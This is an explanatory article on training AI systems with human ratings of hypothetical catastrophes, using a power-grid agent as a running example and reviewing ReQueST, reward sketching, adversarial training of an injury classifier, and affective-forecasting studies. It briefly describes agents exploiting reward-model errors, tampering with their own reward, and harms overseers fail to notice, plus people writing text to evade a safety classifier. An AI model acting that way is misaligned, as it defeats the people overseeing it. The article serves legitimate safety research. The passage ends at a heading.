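# Human judgment of hypothetical catastrophes as feedback for AI systems

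## Why ask people to judge catastrophes that have not happened?

Developers sometimes have to teach an AI system to avoid an event that has never happened and that nobody can allow to happen. They can describe the event to people and ask how bad or how likely it would be. They can then train or test the system on the answers, though people's foresight limits how good this feedback can be.

A catastrophe here is an outcome so harmful and so hard to reverse that no one can let it happen even once to learn from it. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, use the word similarly, for errors that cannot be repaired. They give the example of a self-driving car crash, which no amount of good driving afterwards can make up for.

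### The sampling problem

Machine learning systems normally learn by making mistakes. In reinforcement learning, a system (the "agent") tries an action, receives a number called a reward, and shifts toward the actions that brought higher rewards. Developers then test the system on examples they kept out of training and count how often it fails. Both steps need examples of the failure, but none exist for a catastrophe that has not happened.

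A heavy penalty for disaster does not prevent the first disasters, because an agent that learns by trial and error has to incur the penalty before it can learn from it. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, showed this in Atari games by declaring certain outcomes catastrophic. In Pong, the paddle was not to come near the bottom of the screen. One agent received a penalty for entering this zone that was larger than anything it could win in a game, but nothing blocked it from entering. It learned to stay out most of the time but kept entering at a low, steady rate, because it kept forgetting how bad the zone was and had to go back to relearn it.

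A researcher watched every frame of another agent's play for about four and a half hours and blocked each forbidden move. A classifier trained to imitate the researcher then took over the blocking. The agent had no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the agent could die in more varied ways, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but did not stop.

Theoretical work supports the same conclusion. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) states that trial-and-error algorithms work only on the assumption that catastrophe is impossible. Plaut and colleagues illustrate this with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell", in which an agent faces two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot tell which is which, so it can neither rule out an action nor safely try one.

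An agent needs outside help to learn what is catastrophic without causing a real catastrophe. Developers can build in knowledge of what is dangerous, let the agent make its mistakes in a simulator, or have it ask a person. Saunders and colleagues doubted that anyone could simulate human beings accurately enough for the tasks where safety matters most. Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent that asks a human mentor for help in unfamiliar situations can, under certain assumptions, come to perform nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. One of those assumptions is that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones.

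That proof measures the agent's performance against the mentor's. If the mentor fails to foresee a disaster and takes an action that leads to it, an agent that does the same has done no worse than the mentor, so the guarantee still holds. Avoiding disaster therefore depends on the mentor's foresight rather than the agent's experience.

### Evaluators, reward models and hypothetical feedback

An evaluator is a person whose judgment developers use to train or test an AI system. The best-known way to use these judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In its common form, evaluators compare two outputs of a system and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on many such choices until it can predict how evaluators would rate an output that none of them has seen. They then train the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores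 highly. This saves a great deal of labor because nobody has to rate every output, but the reward model will also score a catastrophic action even if no evaluator ever considered one.

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) surveyed 141 papers in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* and sorted human feedback along nine dimensions. One is whether the feedback concerns something the person has observed. Their running example is a household robot. Telling it that it has just wet the carpet with the mop is observed feedback. Telling it to keep off the carpet whenever it carries a mop is hypothetical feedback, because the rule also covers occasions that have not arisen. The distinction also matters mathematically, because hypothetical feedback, unlike observed feedback, need not come from behavior the system produces in training.

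For catastrophes the line needs to run in a slightly different place. Metz and colleagues count a rating of a language model's text as observed, since the evaluator has the text on the screen. But suppose the text is a plan to disconnect six power lines. The evaluator has observed the plan and has not observed what happens when someone carries it out. A judgment of that outcome is hypothetical feedback in the sense that matters for catastrophes: it concerns behavior or consequences that someone has described or simulated and that have not occurred. (How developers collect such feedback in practice is a subject in itself.)

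### Severity, likelihood and coverage

Risk analysts have long split the question "How dangerous is this?" into three: what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined a risk as a list of scenarios, each with a probability and a measure of the damage, so an analyst has to ask all three questions to draw up the list. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's official definition, *Risk*, also defines risk as the combined answer to these questions.

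An AI agent managing a national power grid would switch lines in and out, tell power stations when to raise or lower their output, and cut off customers when supply runs short. It makes a good test case because so much else depends on electricity, though it would go well beyond current practice. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* reports that grid operators already use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults, and warns that such a system could act erratically in an emergency that its training data barely represent. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first, and that uneven or unauditable outputs hold back wider use.

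An evaluator judges severity when they read about a two-week nationwide power outage in January and rate how bad it would be. To do this well, they need some idea of what else would fail, such as water pumps, food supplies, and hospital generators that run out of fuel. Their ratings also need to rise with the amount of harm, but people's ratings often rise too little.

Judging likelihood takes different knowledge. When the agent proposes delaying repairs on a major line until a cold spell passes, the evaluator has to estimate the chance that the delay leads to a collapse. A collapse may seem likely merely because a similar one comes easily to mind.

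People can rate a scenario only if someone has thought of it. Coverage is the share of possible harmful outcomes that someone has thought of and put to evaluators. For a power grid, it is bound to be small. In the POWER article *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, Hendrik Hamann, a scientist at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, says that the plausible scenarios for a grid can run into the billions, while operators today evaluate only a handful.

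The blackout of April 28, 2025, in Spain and Portugal shows how a list of past cases can miss a hazard. Kurmayer's *Iberian Blackout Was 'First Of Its Kind', EU Expert Panel Concludes* explains that earlier blackouts had typically begun with a sharp drop in voltage. This one came from voltage that rose too fast, after which power stations disconnected one after another. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission system operators, called it "a first of its kind event". An evaluator who worked from past cases would have started with low voltage. Engineers could have understood the hazard, since ENTSO-E's recommendations rely on existing technology, and some may have imagined it. Coverage depends on which scenarios reach the raters, and those may be fewer than the ones specialists have thought of.

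There are practical reasons to keep the three tasks separate. A one-in-10,000 chance of 100,000 deaths and an even chance of 20 deaths both come to ten expected deaths, yet few people would treat them as the same risk. Kaplan and Garrick objected to the formula "probability times consequence" for this reason. A single danger rating for the grid agent's plan also fails to distinguish such risks. More seriously, a low rating doesn't show whether the evaluator thought a collapse was unlikely, thought it was tolerable, or never thought of it.

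Some people distrust a risk analysis because scenarios are missing from it. Kaplan and Garrick suggested adding a category called "other" and estimating its probability like that of any other category, starting from the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. They added that every alternative course of action has unlisted scenarios too, so the objection gives no reason to prefer one option over another. This second point seems too strong, because many of a technology's failures come to light over decades of operation. A new kind of agent has no such record, so "other" deserves more weight for it. The category is also of limited use for training, since nobody can write a description of it for an evaluator to rate, and without a rated example the reward model has nothing specific to learn from.

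In the Atari experiments, the researchers decided beforehand what counted as a catastrophe and chose ones that a person could avert at the last moment. Severity and coverage were settled before the game began, so the overseer only had to see the event coming a few frames ahead. No one overseeing a power grid has these advantages.

### The argument from known biases

In the 2008 chapter *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI, made an early case that people would judge hypothetical catastrophes badly. He applied decades of experimental psychology to risks on the scale of human extinction. Experiments have found that human judgment errs in predictable directions. Experts make these errors as well as students, and offering money generally does not remove them, because the subjects do not know how to do better,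 even when they are careful. He reasoned that high stakes should not remove the errors either, so people will make the same mistakes about global catastrophes as they make about anything else.

Yudkowsky's chapter repeats a saying from the field that people "do not evaluate events, but descriptions of events", and observes that those who would be horrified by a child's cancer can discuss the end of humanity quite calmly. Judging the description instead of the event is usually a lapse, but people who evaluate hypothetical catastrophes have only a description to judge.

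It is unclear how far the argument applies to extinction, because the experiments concerned things like tax increases to save birds, flight insurance, and the dates on which students would finish their theses. Extending their results to extinction was a reasonable extrapolation, but Yudkowsky acknowledged that no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk yet existed, and that his remark about calm discussion of extinction was anecdotal. At least one of the errors could also be reduced. In one experiment, subjects gave ranges that they were 98 percent sure contained the right answer, but 34 percent of the answers fell outside. After feedback and a long explanation of the problem, the figure dropped to 19 percent, still far above the 2 percent that their confidence implied.

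### Scoring a judgment without a true answer

The experimenter could check those subjects' judgments against known right answers. If a hundred evaluators rate two weeks without power at 9 out of 10, nobody can look up the correct rating. Evidence about judgments of catastrophes therefore has to come from other sources, each of which is incomplete.

Researchers can study milder events, for example by asking people how they would cope with a day without electricity and comparing the answers with what people report after living through one. To apply the result to a two-week outage, they have to assume that people's predictions are wrong in the same way for both.

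Checking whether answers are consistent with one another can sometimes expose an error even when the truth is unknown. Yudkowsky describes a study in which one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen and that Russia would invade Poland, and gave significantly higher figures. Two events together cannot be more probable than one of them alone, so at least one group's estimates were wrong, whatever the true probabilities were. Consistency is little evidence of accuracy, though, because an evaluator who always rates blackouts far too low is also consistent.

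Finally, some forecasts can be checked against what happened. In one study, students took 55 days on average to finish their theses, a week longer than they had predicted for the case in which everything went as badly as it possibly could. That is useful evidence about how people imagine a worst case, but national collapses are much rarer than thesis deadlines, so forecasts of them are harder to check. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a grid collapse at one in 10,000 and another puts it at one in a million. Fifty years without a collapse would do little to show who was more accurate, because the first forecast gives that outcome a probability of 99.5 percent and the second gives it nearly 100 percent.

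### Agreement and correctness

Without a true answer to compare against, agreement among evaluators does not establish that their ratings are correct, because they may share an error. Suppose one evaluator's rating is *r* = *s* + *b* + *e*, where *s* is the rating that a fully informed judge would give, *b* is an error that all the evaluators share, and *e* is an error particular to that evaluator. If the individual errors are independent and centered on zero, the average of *n* ratings is *s* + *b* plus a remainder whose variance shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. A large enough panel nearly eliminates the remainder but does not change *b*, and no calculation on the ratings alone can separate *b* from *s*.

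Metz and colleagues make the same distinction between precision, which is low variation over repeated measurements, and unbiasedness, which is the absence of systematic error. Developers can estimate precision by asking the same question again, but to estimate bias they need reference cases with known answers. Metz and colleagues concede that bias is hard to measure where human feedback is the only source of reward. They also expect, without having measured it, that hypothetical feedback will be less consistent than observed feedback, because a person who has to invent an example chooses from a vast space of possibilities. That reason applies more to inventing scenarios than to rating one that is already written. Ratings of a fixed description could be quite consistent and still share a large error.

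People can be very confident in errors they share. In a study of causes of death that Yudkowsky cites, 30 percent of respondents gave odds of more than 50 to 1 that homicides are more frequent than suicides, which is false. Careful methods don't rule out such errors either. The physicist Lord Kelvin concluded from several independent calculations, based on well-established theories, that the Earth could not be as much as 40 million years old. The calculations agreed with each other, but the Earth is more than a hundred times older than that.

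Yudkowsky also warns at length in his chapter against dismissing a judgment just by naming a bias. He cites experiments on political argument in which better-informed subjects were more prone to bias because they had more arguments to use against evidence they disliked. People can use a list of biases in the same way. His rule is to show first that the other side has its facts wrong, and not to bring up their psychology if the facts are right.

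That rule is easy to break when discussing the grid agent. An engineer warns that the agent's plan could black out the country, and a colleague replies that she is only worried because she has been reading about the blackout in Spain. She says he is calm only because he cannot picture forty million people without heating. Both may be right about each other, but that doesn't help them determine whether the voltage would hold. They can use a network model to test that directly, but not to judge how bad two weeks without power would be or to identify failures they have both overlooked.

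## How is feedback on events that have not happened collected and used?

The basic methods for showing evaluators hypothetical catastrophes date from 2016 to 2022. Researchers generated scenes with a learned model of the agent's environment, had people or programs search for failures, or proposed plain-language rules to cover cases nobody had seen. The experiments were small (a dot crossing a square map, sentences of fan fiction), so they are better evidence of how the methods work than of how well they would work in larger settings.

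### Rating states the agent has never visited

In the usual form of RLHF, the agent acts and people then rate what it did. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, pointed out that this feedback only covers outcomes that have already happened. They wanted a way to tell an agent that an outcome is unacceptable before it happens. Their examples include a digital assistant writing an email it should never write and a cooking robot using poisonous ingredients.

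The main obstacle is that a learned reward model is accurate mostly on inputs that resemble its training examples, and a catastrophe resembles few of them. Leike and colleagues note that common neural networks extrapolate linearly far from their training data, so the predicted reward can grow toward plus or minus infinity as situations become more extreme. For example, if a reward model for the grid agent has seen only ordinary days, when cheaper operation was better, it may keep raising the score as the agent cuts spending, long after the grid has become unsafe.

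They therefore proposed "off-policy" feedback, which covers states that an agent does not reach by following its current policy, or rule for choosing actions. A user could volunteer a warning about a pitfall they foresee, or a generative model trained on recorded scenes could make up new situations for people to rate. An agent that plans ahead could then use the reward model to evaluate its plans before acting, and drop any predicted to end badly.

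Leike and colleagues warned that the generative model has the same weakness as the reward model, since it must depict states that nobody has recorded. Its videos might leave out important details, or people might not understand them. So they thought it might be more practical to give the feedback in words, much as people learn about bad outcomes from stories.

### ReQueST: scenes made to order

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm based on generated scenes, called ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". A trajectory, written τ, is a sequence of states and actions.

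The algorithm begins with recordings of an agent moving about at random, with nobody rating it. From these it trains a model of the environment, which gives the probability of each starting state *s*₀ and of each next state, given the current state and the action *a*. Multiplied together, these give a relative probability for a whole trajectory:

*p*(τ) ∝ *p*(*s*₀) × *p*(*s*₁ | *s*₀, *a*₀) × *p*(*s*₂ | *s*₁, *a*₁) × …

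An agent that moves at random during this stage may do real damage. Reddy and colleagues respond that one environment model can serve many later tasks, so the risk need not be taken again for each one. They add that developers could instead train the model on safe demonstrations by experts or on records of past failures.

Next the algorithm makes up trajectories for the evaluator. It makes each one with a single aim in view, and there are four aims:

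- **Uncertainty.** ReQueST trains several reward models on the same labels and looks for a trajectory on which they disagree. It measures disagreement as the average gap (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between each model's label probabilities and the mean of them all.
- **High predicted reward.** The evaluator sees what the reward model currently scores highest. If it is in fact bad, they have caught an error that an agent would have exploited.
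- **Low predicted reward.** This gives the evaluator unsafe states to label, which ordinary data seldom contain.
- **Novelty.** The trajectory should lie far from everything that the evaluator has already labeled.

For each aim, ReQueST searches for the trajectory that maximizes

*J*(τ) + λ log *p*(τ)

Here *J*(τ) measures how well the trajectory serves the aim, log *p*(τ) is higher for trajectories that are more probable under the environment model, and λ ≥ 0 sets how much realism counts. In one scene for the grid agent, every line in the country fails within the same second, with *J* = 5 and log *p* = −20. In another, a storm brings down two lines, with *J* = 3 and log *p* = −10. With λ = 0, the algorithm picks the nationwide failure, which scores 5 to the storm's 3. With λ = 0.5, it picks the storm, which scores −2 to the nationwide failure's −5. The scores are equal at λ = 0.2, and the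 algorithm picks the storm for any larger λ.

At λ = 0 the evaluator may get scenes that make no sense or could never occur. A very high λ keeps the questions close to what the recordings contain. But a model trained on recordings without catastrophes will usually give them a low probability, so the term that removes nonsensical scenes also tends to remove the catastrophes the evaluator most needs to see.

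The evaluator then labels each step of the trajectory good, neutral or unsafe. The reward model learns to predict the probability of each label, and a state's score is the sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by a fixed reward for that label. In one experiment the rewards were 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe. A state with a 40 percent chance of being good and a 5 percent chance of being unsafe then scores 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the agent tends to avoid it. In a car-racing experiment the researchers used 10, 0 and −1 so that the car would not drive too timidly, and the same state would score 3.95. The researchers therefore decide how much an unsafe label counts against a state. The 5 percent is the reward model's uncertainty about which label fits, and no one asks the evaluator to judge how likely an event is.

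After each round, the algorithm retrains the reward models and makes new trajectories. The rounds continue until the evaluator is satisfied with how the high-scoring and low-scoring trajectories look. The developers then deploy an agent that uses both models to plan. It simulates sequences of actions, adds up the predicted rewards for each, and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest total.

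### What the navigation test showed

Reddy and colleagues tested this on a simple map, a square with a goal near one corner and a trap near the opposite one. In training, the agent started in the goal's corner and rarely came near the trap. In the test, it started in the trap's corner and had to find its way around the trap. The comparison methods collected feedback only on states that an agent actually reached in training. They identified none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75 percent of the time. ReQueST's reward model classified 100 percent of the unsafe states correctly, and its agent never entered the trap.

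The high-reward questions also revealed an error of the kind Leike and colleagues had feared. The goal lay up and to the right of the start, and early in training the reward model predicted even higher rewards for positions far past the goal in that direction. ReQueST showed those positions to the evaluator, who labeled them neutral, and this corrected the error before any agent could act on it.

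So a reward model can learn about a danger that the agent has never encountered, but the conditions were about as favorable as possible. A program simulated the evaluators, labeling each state without error from the true reward function. The researchers had written this environment model by hand and set λ to zero. Each question consisted of a single jump from the starting point to any position in the square, so the "scene" was just a place on the map, and the search could reach every danger. The reward model also learned this map from questions about random positions, but more slowly.

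The car-racing game was harder because each state was an image and the algorithm had to learn the environment model. When the search could alter the images freely, it produced incomprehensible trajectories even at high values of λ. The researchers had to start each trajectory from a real recorded state and allow only continuations that the environment model would predict. These realistic trajectories worked best in the game. Removing the low-reward trajectories did the most harm there, because the car seldom left the road in a useful way unless ReQueST searched for trajectories in which it did.

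On the simple map and in a task of recognizing handwritten digits, Reddy and colleagues also tested reward models under the same conditions they were trained in, and real examples did as well as invented ones or better. In the racing game, training and test conditions were always the same, but invented trajectories still worked better, mostly because the real ones were too similar to each other and rarely included unsafe states. Invented scenes helped when the agent's experience included little or no danger. This is always true for catastrophes, but nobody can check the environment model's predictions of them against real events.

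### The same method with real people

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the simulated evaluators with paid contractors. Their agent had a first-person view of a three-dimensional arena, where it had to eat up to three apples. In one version it could fall off the edge. In another it had to avoid two red blocks, because the distance between them determined its reward and bumping them could corrupt it. This version stood in for a system that tampers with its own training.

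Most of the human work went into recording data for the environment model. Twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring the arena while trying to stay safe, 160 person-hours in all, and produced about 15,000 recordings. The rating took ten hours. The environment model generated short clips, and a contractor used the mouse to draw a curve under each one, high where the agent was doing well and low where it was doing badly. Rahtz and colleagues call this curve a reward sketch. One contractor drew 500 sketches in eight hours. The researchers then searched for clips with the highest or lowest predicted reward, and a contractor drew 200 more sketches in two hours.

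In the version with the edge, ReQueST led to between 3 and 20 times fewer unsafe events during training than standard reinforcement learning. Even in its best case, the standard agent fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. All the falls counted for ReQueST were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. However, the ReQueST agent performed less well at the task, eating two apples on average while the standard agent ate all three.

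Rahtz and colleagues also removed every recording that contained an accident and retrained everything. The new agents were about as safe as the old ones, so the method does not need examples of accidents. It does rely to some extent on states near an accident, where an evaluator can see it coming. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The grip is fine until the moment it opens, so there are almost no intermediate states to show an evaluator. A grid agent would have the same problem with any failure that spreads within seconds.

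The written instructions told contractors to draw ratings on a scale from −10 to 10, with about 2.5 for a distant apple and 10 for one within reach. They were to draw −10 as soon as the agent came close to the edge, even if an apple was nearby, and never to draw a value between 0 and −10. The researchers had decided how bad a fall was and how much it mattered relative to an apple before the rating began, so to rate the danger, contractors only had to see whether an edge was near.

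Raters were also told to draw a value of 0 if the clip was too blurry to make out. A view of a blank wall got the same value, so the reward model learned to treat an unrecognizable scene as neutral. This rule did little harm in an arena with apples, but in training a grid agent it would mark outcomes as harmless if the environment model could not depict them.

To find bad sketches, the researchers trained a small reward model and inspected the sketches that it fitted worst. This check catches occasional slips because they do not match the other sketches, but it would miss an error that the contractor made every time.

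### Searching for the failure

Before these experiments, Christiano (2016) proposed a more general scheme in *Learning with catastrophes*, in which the search for failures is part of training. An agent works through a series of episodes, and each produces a transcript of what it observed and did. During training, an "oracle" can decide whether a transcript is catastrophic. For a weak system, the oracle could be a person, such as a quality assurance analyst. Because this person can judge transcripts of events that never happened, training can start before the agent acts in the real world. Once the agent is deployed, there is no time to consult the oracle, and a single catastrophe counts as failure.

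The oracle should mark a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible enough that one could fairly expect it to handle them. If the grid agent cuts off a city because its instruments report a voltage that no grid could produce, the transcript may not meet the plausibility condition. ReQueST uses λ and the environment model to control realism, whereas in Christiano's scheme the evaluator has to judge both realism and harm.

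With unlimited access to the oracle, the training procedure runs the agent in every possible environment before each episode. Whenever it finds a catastrophic transcript, it adds the transcript to the training data with a reward of −1 and restarts the search. The real episode begins only when a search finds no catastrophic transcripts. Christiano observes that this process must eventually end if the underlying learning method is competent.

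There are too many possible environments for a person to judge each one. If a region has 40 power lines and each can be in or out of service, there are 2⁴⁰ combinations, about 1.1 trillion. An evaluator who judged one per second would need about 35,000 years, even if the weather and the demand for power never varied. Christiano suggested instead using an adversary, a second system that plays the environment and earns a reward whenever it produces a catastrophic transcript. Once the adversary has failed in a set number of games, the real episode begins, in the hope that the real environment will not lead to a catastrophe either. Christiano thought the approach had serious problems and could not work alone.

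The scheme assumes that some policies never lead to catastrophe, whatever the environment does. A reader's comment on the post points out that no such policy exists if the evaluator looks only at outcomes and the environment can do anything. An earthquake, for example, can black out a country however well its grid is managed. The commenter suggested either limiting what the environment may do or having the evaluator judge whether the agent's actions would knowably cause the harm. The second seems more natural for a power grid, but it is harder for evaluators, who must decide what the agent could have known as well as recognize a blackout from a description.

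### Labeling injuries in fiction

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) carried out a project of this kind that Christiano had proposed. A language model generated a fourth sentence from three sentences of a story. The "catastrophe" was a fourth sentence that introduced a physical injury to a character. A second model, the classifier, scored each generated sentence and blocked those it rated likely to describe such an injury, but it could let one through.

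Contractors labeled each example injurious, not injurious or "unsure". For training, the researchers counted "unsure" as injurious, the opposite of what the contractors in the arena did with blurry clips. The researchers trained the initial classifier on about 166,000 labeled examples. People then tried to write passages that contained an injury but received a low score from the classifier. Another language model paraphrased the successful passages to create more examples. Finally, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements. The researchers added the results of each round to the training data.

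On a test set of ordinary text, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries (0.08 percent) both before and after all the adversarial training. It also blocked about a quarter of the harmless sentences both times, because the researchers had set it to reject anything with a score above about 0.2 percent. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the reliability to this strict setting. A story can usually still be written when a quarter of the harmless continuations are rejected, but an agent running a power grid might cause a blackout if it refused a quarter of its harmless actions.

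Two misses are too few to measure any improvement, since the true failure rate could be anywhere from roughly 0.01 to 0.3 percent. At the observed rate, about 800 of every million injurious sentences proposed would get through. Adversarial training did make failures harder to find. With the tool, contractors needed 26 minutes on average to beat the final classifier, up from 13 for the initial one. Without the tool, they needed 44 minutes, up from 20. The project still fell short of its original aim. Redwood Research, which ran the study, described that aim in a later review, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, as a system that never produced an injurious sentence, as far as its makers could tell.

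The researchers had two people label each test example and a third break ties, but a tie-breaking vote doesn't show which label was correct. When a classifier is this reliable on ordinary text, its measured failure rate depends heavily on what people count as an injury. With only two misses counted, changing two labels could double the rate.

This task was still easy for people to judge, and the researchers chose it partly so that people without special training could recognize a failure. The harm was in the text, so nobody had to work out what a decision would lead to two weeks later. In one passage that the initial classifier missed, a character looks at his hand and is told that it is his only one, and a reader immediately infers that the other is missing.

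### Principles instead of scenes

Leike and colleagues suggested giving feedback in words instead. Rating a scene gives the reward model information about one case, while a written principle, such as "never cut off a hospital to save wear on equipment", covers every case that fits the description, including ones its author never imagined. Such a principle is a general form of hypothetical feedback, like the rule that a household robot with a mop must stay off the carpet.

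Leike and colleagues had several reasons to expect this to work, though these were conjectures in 2018. People naturally explain themselves in language, so they could give feedback much faster if a system could translate their sentences into training data. A reward model that represents situations in language might also handle new situations better, and in ways that people find easier to predict.

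A person or a language model has to apply the principle to cases. The contractors in the arena applied the principle "stay away from the edge" by hand, sketching frame by frame. When a language model is used, developers give it the principle and two outputs, ask which output fits the principle better, and train a reward model on its answers.

People then use their foresight mainly once, when they write the principle. This makes it practical to consult specialists and argue over the wording, which nobody could do for each of 100,000 labels. But an error in the principle is also more serious, because it affects every comparison as part of the shared error *b*.

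Principles can also conflict in situations that their writers did not consider. Suppose the grid agent has a second rule, to prevent a nationwide collapse. On most days it can obey both rules. But in a severe storm, the only way to prevent the collapse may be to disconnect a region with three hospitals, and the agent cannot tell which rule to follow unless someone has ranked them. The instructions for the arena included such a ranking, with the edge ahead of the apple, which was easy to write because the arena had so few things in it. Anyone ranking the principles for a national grid would have to foresee which of them can conflict.

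Developers can combine principles with scenes by describing a situation in text, letting a language model decide what to do, and rating the decision against the principle. A written scene takes little effort to produce and avoids the problem of blurred images. However, it omits anything its author did not think to mention, and the evaluator cannot explore the scene for more information.

### What these methods take for granted

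A rating of a generated scene is useful only if the scene accurately shows what would happen. In the arena, apples appeared and disappeared, and long clips sometimes degraded into a jumble of colors. If the red blocks were not visible at the start, the environment model put them in arbitrary places, so the researchers had the agent begin each episode facing them. Rahtz and colleagues expected better image generation to help, and video models have improved greatly since 2022. But a sharp picture can still be wrong, and evaluators have less reason to doubt it. An environment model trained on grid records from before April 2025 would probably have shown blackouts that begin with falling voltage. Even convincing scenes of this kind would not have prepared anyone for that month's blackout in Spain and Portugal, which began with rising voltage.

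The researchers who used the arena could at least compare their models with the "real" one. They chose the reward model's settings based on how the resulting agents performed in the arena, and acknowledged that nobody could do this for a real-world task.

Even a faithful scene does not help if the evaluator fails to see the harm in it. Rahtz and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that people can recognize unsafe states in present-day tasks. They thought this assumption might be too strong for future systems, which could find ways to tamper that are harmful precisely because people do not notice them. Christiano made the same point about a powerful system whose catastrophic actions look inoffensive. Reddy and colleagues thought the problem could arise sooner, since users may already be unable to judge an agent that runs public transport or plans a long course of drug treatment. An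 evaluator who reads the grid agent's plan has the same difficulty, because they see a list of switching operations.

Leike and colleagues proposed having other AI systems help the evaluator, for instance by summarizing a plan or checking parts of it. Christiano wanted the evaluator to be a team of people and AI systems that together are more competent than the system being trained. Developers can also simulate the consequences of a plan and show them to the evaluator before asking for a rating, but they then depend on the simulation being accurate.

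Finally, a person or a system has to propose the scenes to be judged. This was hard even in a small arena, where only about ten of the 500 clips that the researchers generated from random actions showed the agent eating an apple, the goal of the task. In the injury study, contractors who attacked the stronger classifiers tended to produce borderline cases. The researchers, using the same tool, found clearer cases with direct injuries, partly because they had different ideas about where to look. Most of the final classifier's weaknesses had also been present in earlier versions, so they could have been found sooner.

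A search program has a different limit, because it can produce only events that its model can represent. ReQueST found the trap because the trap lay inside the square and the search could produce any point there. If a model of the grid contains lines, switches and power stations, a search can produce any combination of their failures. Unless someone has also put the fuel depot in the model, the search cannot produce a scenario in which hospital generators run out of fuel because the depot's pumps have no power.

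## Do people judge described outcomes as they would judge the real ones?

Suppose an evaluator reads about a two-week power outage in January, in which hospital generators run out of fuel, and rates its severity 9 out of 10. Testing whether they would give the same rating after living through it would require cutting off a country's power. Psychologists have made this comparison for smaller misfortunes, such as breakups and lost elections, and for a few grave ones, such as kidney failure. Their studies are the closest thing we have to a test of how well people judge severity from a description.

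### How forecasts compare with experience

Affective forecasting means predicting how one will feel in a future situation. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* (Mathony and Messerli, 2022) describes the usual method for studying it. One group, the forecasters, predict how happy they will be after some event, and another group, the experiencers, report how happy they are after going through it. If people predicted their feelings perfectly, the two groups' averages would match. Most studies have found that forecasters expect stronger and longer-lasting feelings than experiencers report, which psychologists call the impact bias.

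Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, asked students at the University of Texas about romantic breakups. The 194 students who had never been through one rated their current happiness at an average of 5.27 on a scale from 1 to 7. They predicted that their general happiness two months after a breakup would average 3.89, a drop of about 1.4 points. The 36 students whose relationships had ended within the past two months reported an average of 5.42, so they were no less happy on average than the students who had never had a breakup.

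The two groups were different people, which weakens the comparison. Some of those who had been through a breakup had presumably ended the relationship themselves, while the forecasters may have pictured being left. Gilbert and colleagues therefore turned to assistant professors, practically all of whom want tenure, a permanent post. Those still waiting for a decision predicted an average happiness of 3.42 over the first five years after a refusal, while those refused within the past five years reported 4.71, though that second group had only seven people. For the sixth to tenth years, the forecast (4.97) was close to what people reported (5.23).

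A third study interviewed the same voters before and after an election for governor of Texas, which avoids the problem of comparing different people. However, the researchers reached only 25 of the 57 voters for the second interview. Supporters of the losing candidate expected their happiness to be 4.07 a month after the election, but it was 5.33. Across the three studies, the average effect (as a correlation) was around 0.4 for bad events and no more than 0.12 for good ones, so the error was mostly about bad events, which are what evaluators of catastrophes have to judge.

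### Why the forecasts overshoot

Gilbert and colleagues listed six possible causes, two of which have since received most of the attention. One is focalism, in which people who imagine an event think only about it and forget that the rest of life will continue.

Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000), in *Focalism*, tested this with American college football fans. In one experiment, 27 students predicted how happy they would be after a coming game, then reported how happy they were the day after their team won. Some had first filled in a "diary" of an ordinary day later in the term, estimating the hours they would spend in class, at meals or with friends. Students without the diary expected the win to raise their happiness by 1.43 points on a nine-point scale, but the day after it they were 0.14 points below their usual level. Students who had filled in the diary expected a rise of only 0.08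 points and were 0.54 below. The sample was tiny, and the difference between the two groups' errors was only marginally significant by the standard test. The proposed explanation is that people predicting their reaction to an event overlook the other things that will occupy their thoughts. A separate group of fans gave this some support. When the researchers asked them on a Monday or Tuesday what they had been thinking about that day, only 3 of their 283 answers mentioned Saturday's game.

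The other cause is immune neglect. People explain away, reinterpret and make peace with bad events, much as the body fights an infection, but they do not foresee that they will. Before George W. Bush was elected governor of Texas, his opponent's supporters rated him 2.93 out of 7 as a future governor and expected to rate him the same a month after a victory. A month after he won, they rated him 3.60, although he had not yet taken office and his performance as governor could not explain the change.

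People may also have the wrong event in mind. Gilbert and colleagues point out that "going blind" could mean losing one's sight slowly from a congenital defect or suddenly while rescuing a child from a fire. *Time heals all wounds?*, a 2023 paper on how people expect feelings to fade, adds that extreme examples are the most memorable, so people give them too much weight when predicting their feelings.

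These causes probably don't work the same way in a catastrophe. Focalism inflates a forecast because classes, dinners and work go on after the football game and take people's minds off it. A two-week blackout would disrupt most of those activities too. If evaluators of the grid agent filled in a diary for the tenth day without power, they might well raise their ratings, because they would notice how many of the day's activities need electricity. Adaptation is also easier for people who still have their homes, health and families. The experiments explain why people overestimate the effect of a setback in an otherwise intact life, but they give little reason to expect the same error when much of that life has gone.

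### The dispute over the questions

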